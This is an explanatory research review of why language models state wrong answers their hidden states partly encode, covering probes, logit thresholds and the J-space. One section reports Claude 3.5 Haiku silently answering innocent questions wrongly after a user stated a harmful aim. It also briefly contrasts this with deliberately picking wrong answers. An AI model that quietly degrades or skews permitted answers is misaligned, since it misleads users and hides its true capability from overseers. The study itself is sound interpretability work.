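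A signal that stays the same when the question changes can't measure whether the answer fits the question. It may instead reflect what wrong answers tend to look like, or whether the details in a longer answer are consistent with each other and with what the model has stored.

If the signal comes from reading the answer, it also comes too late to prevent that answer. Suppose a model writes that Marta Obrecht, the invented chemist, moved to Leiden in 1931. A signal that arises only when the model processes "1931" can't change that token because, as Azaria and Mitchell pointed out, a model can't revise what it has written. The model could still add "but I'm not certain" in the next sentence if its training had taught it to connect the signal to such a phrase.

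Luo and colleagues found that answer-anchored signals were more common for obscure subjects and that answers with these signals were less accurate. If so, the signal that an answer may be wrong tends to come late on the questions where the model is more likely to make a mistake. For well-known facts, which the model usually gets right, the signal depends more on the question.

The method may exaggerate this pattern. Suppose blocking the question makes the probe more likely to rate any answer as wrong. Answers it already rated as wrong would then keep their rating, and the researchers would classify them as answer-anchored. That alone would make answer-anchored answers less accurate on average.

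The evidence on timing is also indirect. Luo and colleagues saw the same split when they applied the probe to the token just before the key words of the answer, for example the "is" in "It is Columbia". The model hasn't yet written those key words, so some of the signal that seems independent of the question may arise early enough to influence them.

Still, the distinction helped detect errors. With Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, an ordinary probe had an AUC of 0.70. Two ordinary probes combined reached 0.71, while two probes that each specialised in one kind of signal reached 0.75. Strengthening or weakening the model's attention to the question, depending on the kind of signal, raised the AUC to 0.79. Another probe could distinguish the two kinds of signal, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.93 in three models. The hidden states evidently differ between the two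 kinds, even if the method misclassifies some answers.

### A refusal feature that blocks the right option

Sometimes the right answer is available in time, but another feature keeps the model from using it. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two options each, and it answered all of them correctly. Its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the user first stated a harmful aim, such as wanting to make a guest ill before asking which of two foods spoils faster.

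When the user stated a harmful aim, Haiku usually still represented the right option as correct. The researchers tested this with a "correct answer" feature, which is normally more active on the right option than on the wrong one. The feature was weaker when the user stated a harmful aim, but it was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases. For most of its wrong choices, therefore, Haiku represented the right answer but didn't give it.

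Another possibility is that Haiku selected the right option as usual and a later layer then reversed the choice. To rule this out, the researchers looked at the attention heads that normally carry the right option forward to the answer. Such a head scores each earlier token by how well the features there match those at the position where the model is about to answer, then takes most of its information from the highest-scoring tokens. With a harmful aim in the prompt, these heads no longer reliably favoured the right option, so the failure occurred before any later layer could reverse the choice.

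The cause was largely a feature that the researchers call "refuse and redirect". In ordinary conversations, it is active when Claude detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. In the multiple-choice questions, it lowered the heads' scores for tokens where "harm detection" features were active. This pair of features had an effect 3.4 standard deviations below the average for randomly chosen pairs.

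An example with invented numbers shows how this can change the answer. Suppose a head can attend only to two options, and gives the right one a score of 3 and the wrong one a score of 1. The right option then gets e^2 / (1 + e^2), or 88%, of the attention. Now suppose the refusal feature subtracts 2.5 from the right option's score, because its content looks more harmful, and 0.2 from the wrong one's. The scores become 0.5 and 0.8, and the right option's share falls to 43%, even though the "correct answer" feature still raises its score.

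Steering experiments support this account. When the researchers weakened the refusal feature, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 93%, and weakening it only where some of the middle-layer heads read it worked equally well. (This 93% is a separate measurement from the share of cases where the "correct answer" feature favoured the right option, and the researchers don't report whether both used the same questions.) Strengthening "harm detection" on the wrong option, so that the heads avoided that option too, restored accuracy to 81%.

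Weakening "harm detection" on the right option should also have helped, but it didn't consistently. The researchers suggest that the model may spread its assessment of harm over many features and layers, so that weakening one feature isn't enough. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, comparable to results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

Haiku scored 48.1%, about what guessing would give. A model that reliably and deliberately picked wrong answers to frustrate a dangerous user would score close to zero. The attention patterns also suggest that Haiku lost its normal way of finding the right option, rather than finding it and choosing the wrong one.

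The base model answered every question correctly even when the user stated a harmful aim, so the failure comes from post-training. The researchers don't know whether post-training created the blocking mechanism or extended one the base model already had. The default "can't answer" features make Haiku decline openly, but here it answered with no sign of interference.

This mechanism can't explain why a model would call Sydney the capital of Australia, since nothing about that question suggests harm, but it might affect some other innocent questions. The researchers found that the same refusal feature lowers attention to medical symptoms, which may be part of why the model sends users to a doctor instead of suggesting a diagnosis.

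### The part of the hidden state that a model can report

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a model can report and reason flexibly with only a small part of what its hidden states contain. This limit may apply to questions of any kind. They mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is much newer and larger than the models in the arithmetic experiments.

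To find this part, the researchers calculated a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving a hidden state along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to write "spider", immediately or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts so that each direction would reflect a general tendency to write the word rather than its role in a particular sentence. At any point, only about 25 of these directions are strongly active. The researchers call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space, after the Jacobian, the matrix that describes these effects. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the hidden states.

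In one experiment, the model was asked to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers calculated the model's usual representation of each item and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. They replaced one part of the chosen item's representation with the same part of another item's. Replacing the part inside the J-space put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for the part outside, even though the outside part made up about 93% of the representation.

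The J-space also carries intermediate steps that the model never writes. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must first identify the spider. Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 such prompts, replacing the J-space part of the intermediate step changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Replacing the rest of the step did so 28% of the time, which fell to 6% when the researchers also kept the change from spreading into the J-space.

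Other tasks don't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It evidently had information about the language that it could use to continue the passage but not to answer questions about it.

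### What the model can do without it

Gurnee and colleagues then removed most of the J-space's contents by deleting the ten most active directions at every token, over a range of layers. They spared directions for words that the model was already likely to write next, because they wanted to disrupt the model's reasoning and not simply prevent it from saying the answer.

Even the strongest version of this ablation had almost no effect on the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU (a broad exam of academic subjects), find an answer in a supplied passage, or judge sentiment and grammar. But accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider, fell almost to zero. The ablated model also did worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not ablated, at summarising, translating, completing analogies and answering TriviaQA questions.

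MMLU and TriviaQA both test knowledge, but MMLU supplies the answer as one of several options, while TriviaQA requires the model to produce it. Without most of its J-space, the model could still recognise right answers on MMLU but was much worse at recalling them on TriviaQA. Similarly, the probe in *Inside-Out* could pick out answers that the models never produced in 1,000 attempts. The comparison between MMLU and TriviaQA is rough, because their questions differ and many MMLU questions need more than a stored fact.

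These results suggest how a probe might find an answer that a model can't give. A probe can read any part of the hidden state, including the 90% or more outside the J-space. If the information that favours "Canberra" is in that larger part, a probe could detect it even though the model has little ability to report it or reason with it. The same could be true of a signal that a name is unfamiliar.

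Information outside the J-space may still enter it later. When the model breaks a text into lines of equal length, it tracks how many characters it has written, but no number appears in its J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear there and the model answered correctly. The wording of a question may therefore determine what enters the J-space, which would fit the view that some questions fail to retrieve a stored fact.

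Information in the J-space is not always expressed either. The researchers asked Claude to choose between two options when it clearly preferred one, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap, and wrote the start of its reply so that it picked the other. "BUT" then became strongly active in the J-space, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been made to pick. When they instead made it begin with a factual error it could easily recognise, such as a wrong capital city, it nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

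Nobody has yet shown that the answers models fail to express are outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues didn't study questions that the model got wrong while a probe favoured the right answer. A direct test would take such questions, split the probe's direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside, and measure which part carries the signal. Their method also assigns directions only to single tokens, so it could miss an answer such as "Volvo Buses" even if the model were ready to output it.

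The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many specialised processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, call the finding a landmark in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* but say the comparison has limits. The J-space's directions share units with everything else in the hidden state, so it isn't a separate component. Its 25 or so active directions also overlap in meaning and probably represent only about six distinct ideas.

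They also proposed testing whether the J-space encodes confidence, errors, and the boundary between what the model knows and doesn't know. This matters most for unexpressed doubt, but there is little evidence so far. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model not to think about something while it copied a sentence, the forbidden concept usually entered the J-space anyway, often along with "damn" or words such as "failure". But they haven't shown that the failure caused those words to appear, and the experiment didn't test factual knowledge.

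Dehaene and Naccache describe another limit, which comes from layer order. In the brain, information in the workspace can feed back to the circuits that produced it, but information in a model's J-space can reach only higher layers during a single pass. So it would still come too late for a check like the one that missed 5 + 8 = 16. They note that a model can partly make up for this by writing. Consistent with this, Gurnee and colleagues' ablation lowered the model's scores on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working.

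## The view that the right answer reaches the output scores and loses

The right answer can make it through all the layers and still lose at the last step, when the model picks a token. On this view, the logits contain good evidence for "no" or "Canberra", but another token scores higher. Anyone who can see the logits could then find that evidence without a probe.

The strongest case comes from Villuri and colleagues, who gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, the premises of a logical argument and a candidate conclusion. The model had to reply YES if the conclusion followed and NO if it didn't. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half had a single change that made them invalid, usually a negation. The model answered YES every time, so it was right on half of them. Reversing the order of the two options made no difference.

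A probe on the model's hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, even for forms of argument not in its training data. The model's own margin between YES and NO also separated them, with an AUC of 0.89, and valid conclusions tended to have higher margins. But every margin was above zero, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above it, so the differences between margins never affected the answer.

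The probe was partly detecting how plausible a conclusion sounds, since its AUC was 0.82 even when the model saw the conclusions without the premises. But on the invalid conclusions that only switched the roles of two things in the sentence, the AUC was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them, so the model had done some logical checking.

### Moving the threshold

Four invented margins show how a model can rank conclusions fairly well and still give the same answer to all of them.

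| Conclusion | Valid? | Margin | Answer with the threshold at 0 | Answer with the threshold at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 5.2 | YES | YES |
| B | yes | 3.4 | YES | YES |
| C | no | 3.8 | YES (wrong) | YES (wrong) |
| D | no | 2.1 | YES (wrong) | NO |

The valid conclusion has the higher margin in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. With the usual threshold of 0, the model is right on two of the four conclusions. If it answers YES only when the margin is above 3, it is right on three. No threshold gets all four right, because C has a higher margin than B and moving the threshold doesn't change that ranking.

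Villuri and colleagues did the same with the real margins. They chose the threshold using 29 of their 30 forms of argument, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until each form had been tested. The best threshold was about 2.9, and it raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked just as well and required no labelled answers, though it did require knowing that half the conclusions were valid.

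Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. Accuracy rose to 81.4%, and the average margin fell from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero. The AUC of the margin hardly changed (0.88 before, 0.89 after), so the examples mainly shifted the margins relative to the threshold rather than teaching the model more logic. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, probably because the reasoning added computation.

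### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

A model that answers YES to everything might have a misplaced threshold, evidence that never reaches its logits, or no evidence at all. Villuri and colleagues distinguish these cases by comparing the margin with a probe.

| Case | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What could improve the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | a different threshold |
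| Concealed | near 0.5 | high | access to the hidden states |
| Absent | low | low | nothing that only reads the model's existing states |

The failure on the logic test is mostly miscalibration, with a small concealed part, since the probe's AUC was 0.08 higher than the margin's. This gap nearly disappeared in larger models of the same family.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the model writes freely | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
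| Accuracy when it must choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion one when it wrote freely, because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. When it had to choose between YES and NO, fitting a new threshold did not help, because its threshold was already in about the right place.

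Some concealed evidence remained in the larger models. The 4-billion-parameter model got 82 conclusions wrong, and a probe got 63% of those (about 50) right. But the probe's overall accuracy was only 95.0%, compared with the model's 93.2%, so the probe must have been wrong on about 30 conclusions that the model got right.

In the other task, a maze, the model read a list of an ant's moves on a grid, such as "move 3 units left", and had to say whether the ant ended up at a given position. The wrong positions were the true endpoints of other routes, so the model couldn't judge from the position alone. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On routes of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, which suggests that the model hadn't worked out the position at all. On routes of two or three moves, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70. The evidence here was weak and the margin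 missed more of it than in the logic task, so moving the threshold would help little. A 1.7-billion-parameter model's results were more like those in the logic task. Its margin had an AUC of 0.80, and a fitted threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

### How the prompt shifts the margins

Villuri and colleagues also tested the logic questions in 120 combinations of five models, three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of options. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy depended almost entirely on how far the average margin was from zero. When the average was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was at chance, however good the model's ranking was. The same model could answer YES to everything under one wording and NO to everything under another.

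The remaining versions used arbitrary labels, such as "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one. In one of them, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse. The model evidently distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones but assigned them the wrong letters, and no choice of threshold can fix that error.

Researchers had studied such biases long before they connected them to hidden knowledge. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) found that GPT-3 favoured answers that were frequent in the prompt, appeared near its end, or were common in the training text, such as "United States" over "Saint Lucia". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models are strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no".

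In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) independently tested a correction of this kind. They measured the average log-probability of each possible answer over 100 practice questions and subtracted it from that answer's score on new questions. On yes-or-no questions about short stories, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, from 59.0% to 87.9%, but raised the assistant version's accuracy only from 86.6% to 88.7%. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, accuracy changed by less than one point in both models, so a constant preference for one letter can't explain why they got between a quarter and a half of the questions wrong.

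Bhatt and Ivanova also found that a correction measured on one model or prompt format kept most of its benefit on another in only about 10% of cases. A developer would therefore have to measure the bias again for each kind of question, which is easy for a benchmark but hard for a chatbot whose users can ask anything.

### Late layers that override an earlier answer

Late layers can also damage the ranking itself, which a misplaced threshold leaves intact. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave older models prompts with up to 40 wrongly labelled examples, such as positive film reviews labelled "negative". They tracked how the model's answer developed using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer. This gives the logits the model would have produced if it had stopped at that layer.

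In the early layers, the predictions were about equally accurate whether the examples in the prompt were right or wrong. In GPT-J, the wrong examples began to make the predictions worse at around layer 13 or 14 on nearly all the tasks. When the researchers switched off everything after layer 16, average accuracy with wrong examples rose from 37.4% to 47.7%. With correct examples, the same change lowered accuracy only from 65.5% to 64.0%.

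Part of the cause was a few late attention heads that attend to earlier examples of the same kind and copy their labels. Removing five of them reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with wrong ones by 39% on average. Halawi and colleagues had already corrected their accuracy figures for any constant preference for one label, so the gap was more than a threshold problem. But their prompts were deliberately misleading, and a model that copies 40 consistent examples is arguably following the prompt. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) reports that skipping certain late layers can also improve performance on ordinary factual tasks.

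### Reading and writing the first token

An open question has no fixed pair of answers to put a threshold between. "Canberra" may compete with "Sydney" on one question, and "Turin" with "Rome" on the next. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode*, extended the idea of a margin to such questions by looking only at the first token of the answer. (The study by Sok and colleagues that supplied first tokens as hints has the same main title.)

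The researchers count the right token as "read" from a model's hidden states if, somewhere in the middle layers, it scores higher than up to eight decoys, which are answers to other questions of the same type. They count it as "written" by the model if its final logit is the highest among all tokens that contain a letter or digit. They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions each about facts such as where people were born and who wrote particular books.

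Depending on the model, the logit lens recovered the right token in 23 to 42% of the cases where the model failed to write it. A trained probe did so in 27 to 31%, compared with 10 to 15% for a control probe trained on random labels. Choosing at random among nine candidates would give 11%. So the middle layers contain some evidence for answers that the model doesn't give. But the methods often recovered answers to different questions, and the logit lens, the trained probe and a corrected version of the lens all agreed on only 10 to 16% of the failures.

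Ruscio and Thompson then split the margin into two parts:

margin of the right token = baseline + item-specific part

The baseline is the margin the model would produce from its average final hidden state over many questions. The item-specific part comes from the difference between the hidden state for this question and that average. Suppose someone was born in Turin, but the model writes "Rome". With invented numbers, the average hidden state might give "Rome" a logit of 9 and "Turin" 6, so the baseline is 6 − 9 = −3. This question adds 3 to "Rome" and 5 to "Turin", so the item-specific part is +2. The final logits are 12 and 11, the margin is −1, and the model writes "Rome" even though this question raised the logit for "Turin" more.

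In most of the failures, the right answer lacked support of its own and was not simply crowded out by a more common word. Baseline logits were higher for the wrong token in 67 to 82% of the failures, and they tended to be higher for more common tokens, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.57. But when Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction associated with word frequency from the final hidden state, the right token won in only 1.7 to 5.4% of the failures, hardly more than after a random change of the same size.

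### Strengthening the right answer

Ruscio and Thompson next strengthened the right token by adjusting the final hidden state. They set the state's component along the direction that raises the token's logit to the level typical of questions the model had answered correctly. The right token then scored highest in 83 to 92% of the failures, compared with at most 0.6% after a random change of the same size. Weakening the wrong token in a similar way worked in only 3 to 8% of cases. In five newer base models, strengthening the right token was less effective, working in 47% of the failures in the smallest model and 85% in the largest.

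These results correct an earlier version of the paper, which had twice applied the scaling step that comes before the logits. In Qwen2.5-3B, the top token from the distorted logits matched the model's own only 16% of the time, compared with 98% after the correction. Ruscio and Thompson have withdrawn the earlier conclusion that some models fail because the right answer is too weak and others because its rival is too strong. The earlier version also reported that strengthening the answer almost never helped Qwen2.5-3B, but in the corrected results it works in 91% of that model's failures.

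The high success rates are weak evidence of what the models had encoded, because the researchers had to know the right answer to strengthen it. The same change could presumably make a model write many wrong names too. The change worked less often on failures where the middle layers contained evidence for the right token than on other failures with similar margins, by 7 to 16 percentage points, although the difference was clear in only five of the eight models. It should have worked best on those failures if it let the model output an answer it already favoured internally.

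Even when the models continued from the right first token, they gave the correct full answer in only 31 to 38% of the failures. That is within the range Sok and colleagues reached by supplying the first token as text, so changing the hidden state may achieve little more than giving that hint.

### One answer, several first tokens

A right answer can also lose because its probability is divided among several ways of writing it. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even when both are right. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave probabilities of 0.24 to "Saint", 0.12 to "St" and 0.13 to "C", about half in total. But it began a wrong answer with "Mos", because that single token had a higher probability,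 0.31, than any of the three.

To measure how common this is, Yeom and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin the right answer. In nine post-trained models, this total was at least 0.2 in 16 to 47% of errors, and the share rose with model size. In about 80% of these cases, however, the model wrote a first token that fitted the right answer and then continued with a wrong one. For example, it might write "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith, and the probability of "Adam" may have reflected Levine, not Smith. The remaining cases, in which the model chose a first token that didn't fit the right answer, made up only 3 to 10% of all errors.

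In the large post-trained models, the right answer usually had nearly all its probability on one token, but a wrong answer still scored higher. Treating variants such as "Saint" and "St" as the same answer would therefore help mainly in small models and base models.

### What a lost margin leaves unexplained

Under greedy decoding, whenever a model gives a wrong answer, the wrong token has a higher logit than the right one at the point where the two answers diverge. This is true whether the model never learned the fact, the question failed to retrieve it, or a refusal feature blocked the right option. So "the right answer lost" explains the error only when the evidence in the logits is good and something identifiable, such as a misplaced threshold, overrides it. Villuri and colleagues show this for yes-or-no logic questions in a very small model. Ruscio and Thompson don't show it for open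 questions, and some of their results suggest an earlier cause. When one wording of a question succeeded and another failed, copying a late hidden state from the successful run into the failed one usually made the right token win, so the failed run already lacked support for the right answer before the last quarter of the layers.

The logic test also measured recognition, not recall. A better threshold might help a model reject "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, but the model would still have to produce "Canberra". For stored facts, a poor threshold doesn't explain most of the recognition gap either. In *Inside-Out*, the probe ranked candidate answers much better than P(True) did, and moving a threshold can't change a ranking.

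The margin also doesn't show which part of training caused the error. Preference training can't have created the bias towards YES, because the base version of Qwen3-0.6B already had it, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero. The base version of the 4-billion-parameter model had an average margin of almost exactly zero. Villuri and colleagues conclude that pretraining leaves the bias in small models and that the bias disappears as models get larger, though they tested only these two base models.

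Post-training may still raise the probability of the wrong answers that beat right ones. Yeom and colleagues examined cases where a wrong first token beat a right answer that had substantial probability. The wrong token's average probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest post-trained Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.30 in base models of every size. Multiplying all the logits by the same factor above 1 would also make the top token more probable, without changing which token is on top. The increase is therefore better evidence about why models state wrong answers so confidently than about why the answers are wrong.

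The threshold account could in principle extend to unexpressed doubt. Nguyen and colleagues' margin between answering and abstaining also determines which of two kinds of reply the model gives. This margin might be higher for real people than for Marta Obrecht, the invented chemist, yet favour an answer for both. Moving the threshold would then let the model say "I don't know" about her without new training. None of these threshold experiments tested this, and if the margin were the same for both, the doubt would have to come from the hidden states instead.

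## Whether the internal signals track truth

Every explanation so far assumes that the hidden states contain useful information, either evidence for the right answer or a sign that an answer is wrong. There are three reasons to doubt this. A probe may detect only that a model is recalling something, whether or not it is true. It may add little information beyond the model's output. Or it may only measure how hard a question is, in which case another model's hidden states would work just as well.

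### Recall or truth

Barack Obama was born in Honolulu but worked for years in Chicago, and texts often mention him and the city together. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is relying on a real association. A model that says Brenda Johnston, a name it knows nothing about, was born in Portland is relying on almost nothing connected with her. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states give away errors like "Portland" but mostly not errors like "Chicago". On their account, hidden states reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. (Their own example of a true completion, that Obama studied in Chicago, is false. He taught there.)

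They had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 sentences of this type. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table gives the AUCs of three measures for separating each type of error from Llama's right answers.

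| Measure | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

When a model recalls something about a subject, attention carries that information to the last token, so the hidden states for different subjects diverge. In unassociated errors, little information reaches the last token, so the hidden states stay similar and a probe can learn what they have in common. Associated errors share no such pattern, which also makes it hard to train a model to decline them. After Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. After the same training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new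 questions of that kind.

A made-up date for the non-existent Marta Obrecht would be an unassociated error, so these results support the claim that models encode doubt about her. "Sydney" as the capital of Australia looks like an associated error, and the evidence is much weaker for those. Associated errors accounted for about 29% of Llama's errors on popular subjects, compared with 16% overall.

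Part of this result follows from the labelling, which defines associated errors by a response to the subject's name that correct answers also show. Cheang and colleagues found the same similarity when they disturbed the hidden states directly, which is better evidence. But an AUC of 0.69 is still well above chance, and the answer's probability did not help identify these errors. The hidden states therefore contained some evidence of error that the answer's probability lacked, though too little to rely on.

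When Luo and colleagues kept the answer "Columbia" but changed the question to ask about a different state, the probe's output often changed, so the probe was sensitive to whether the answer fitted the question. But a signal of association would change too, because Columbia has little to do with Ohio. A stricter test would keep both Obama and Chicago and change only the relation, from "was born in" to "worked in".

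Probes can also look better than they are if the false statements are too easy to spot. Azaria and Mitchell's false statements included "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, replaced such sentences with false ones that the model rated about as probable as the true ones. For Llama 2-7B, the probe's best average accuracy fell from 83% to 77%, so most of the signal remained. On statements that the models had written themselves in answer to TriviaQA questions, average accuracy was between 55% and 60%, not much better than guessing.

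This last test was unusually hard because Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in about half of ten attempts. They also used two old models, and their probe read the last token, whereas Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the exact words of the answer. The result is a good reason to be cautious about probes trained and tested on tidy sentences, but it doesn't show that the signal is missing when models write their own answers.

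### What a probe adds to the output

Even a probe that tracks truth well may add little if the model's output contains the same information. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates right answers from wrong ones, and used it to choose among the options in multiple-choice questions. One draft, covering five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, compares the direction with only one output-based method, cloze scoring. In cloze scoring, the model is shown the question without the options, and the option whose text has the highest probability is chosen. The direction scored up to 32 percentage points higher on knowledge tests and 38 to 52 points higher on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions.

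Another draft covers 12 models and includes a stronger baseline, in which the model sees all the options labeled with letters. On knowledge tests, the direction beat cloze scoring in 34 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, but the best lettered method beat the direction in all 36. The direction's large leads over cloze scoring on these tests therefore probably came mostly from a weak baseline rather than from knowledge the models couldn't express.

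On TruthfulQA, however, the same draft reports that the direction beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, all except Qwen2.5-14B. This is expected if popular myths raise the probability of false answers while the hidden states still mark them as false. But the true answers in TruthfulQA also tend to be worded differently from the false ones, so the direction could be partly detecting wording rather than truth.

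Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, used a stronger baseline that combined everything available without hidden states, including the question, the answer's text and length, token probabilities, and agreement between repeated attempts. They then measured how much adding a probe raised the AUC on two cybersecurity tasks. In the open-ended task, the model had to give the catalogue number of an attack technique or a software weakness.

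| Model and task | Output only | Probe only | Both | Gain from the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, open-ended | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.0016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, open-ended | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.0289 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.0596 |

On the open-ended task, the probe looks excellent on its own but adds almost nothing. This is largely because Li and colleagues counted a response as wrong only if it contained a number that doesn't exist in the catalogue. Many of the same numbers appeared in both the training and test data, so for Qwen the number alone was enough to reach an AUC of 0.983. A real number for the wrong technique would have counted as right, so this task provides little evidence about truth in the ordinary sense.

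The multiple-choice results are more favourable to probes. In both models, the probe alone did better than all the output information together. For Llama, the gain from adding the probe to the baseline fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387 when the baseline also included the explanation that Llama wrote with its answer. Removing the token probabilities and repeated attempts from the baseline increased the gain but made the combined detector worse. A large gain may therefore mean only that the baseline included too little information.

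Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's success comes from reading the model's output confidence. The probes predicted a model's error on each next token in Wikipedia text. Across 14 models, controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the probe's signal (range 44 to 76%). In GPT-2, for example, the correlation between the probe's score and the model's error fell from 0.51 to 0.29.

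The remaining signal depended on the model's design and training. In Pythia, a family of models trained in the same way, three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer ended up with almost no signal, while six with other designs kept it. One of the three showed the signal early in training but lost it as its predictions improved, so good prediction evidently doesn't guarantee readable hidden states.

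Carmichael also tried a probe on question answering without training it for that task. It flagged 20% of cases and caught about one in eight of the confident errors that a check on output confidence missed. Taken literally, this is worse than flagging 20% of cases at random, which would catch about one in five, so it is weak evidence that such a probe can detect errors. His probes measured the quality of next-token predictions, which he explicitly distinguishes from truth. A model can predict a false sentence well if many people have written it.

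None of these results shows that models express all they encode. "Output" here includes token probabilities and repeated attempts, which a user who reads a single answer never sees. If these indicate that "1931" is probably wrong but the model answers "1931" without a hedge, the user still doesn't learn of the doubt. But if the evidence reaches the output scores, as it did in the logic test where a misplaced threshold hid it, the explanation lies in how the model turns scores into words, and a probe is unnecessary.

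### Whether another model would do as well

A probe that predicts errors from the question alone may be detecting that the question is hard, rather than something particular to the model. *Masked by Consensus* tests this by training two probes to predict whether a model will answer correctly. One reads that model's own hidden states, and the other reads a different model's hidden states for the same question. Over full sets of questions, the probe that read the model's own states did not reliably predict better than the other.

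The three main models in the study, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. With 80% agreement, a probe that perfectly detected when Gemma was right would also be correct about Llama 80% of the time, without any information about Llama. The researchers therefore compared the probes on the questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

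On factual questions where the models disagreed, probes of the model's own hidden states did better than outside probes in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was about 5% of the distance between the best outside probe's AUC and a perfect AUC, so if the outside probe scored 0.50, the model's own would score 0.525. This small advantage appeared only from about layer 10 to 15 onwards and grew in deeper layers, as one would expect if it came from retrieving stored facts. In mathematics there was no advantage, and on one set of school problems the outside probes did better in most layers.

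That contrast makes sense because a model's ability to name a singer's birthplace depends partly on what it has stored, while a long calculation is hard for any model of similar ability. The test also puts outside probes at a disadvantage. If a probe uses Gemma's states to predict whether Llama will be right, but relies on signs that Gemma itself will be right, it must fail on questions that only one of the two models gets right. That failure is still evidence for private signals, because it could happen only if Gemma's states contain something specific to Gemma.

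These probes use only the question, so they are relevant to unexpressed doubt. To detect an unexpressed answer, a probe must be able to separate two answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests for both kinds of signal, using models that pass text through the same layers several times. Once the baseline included question difficulty, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to predictions across questions. They could still help separate a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

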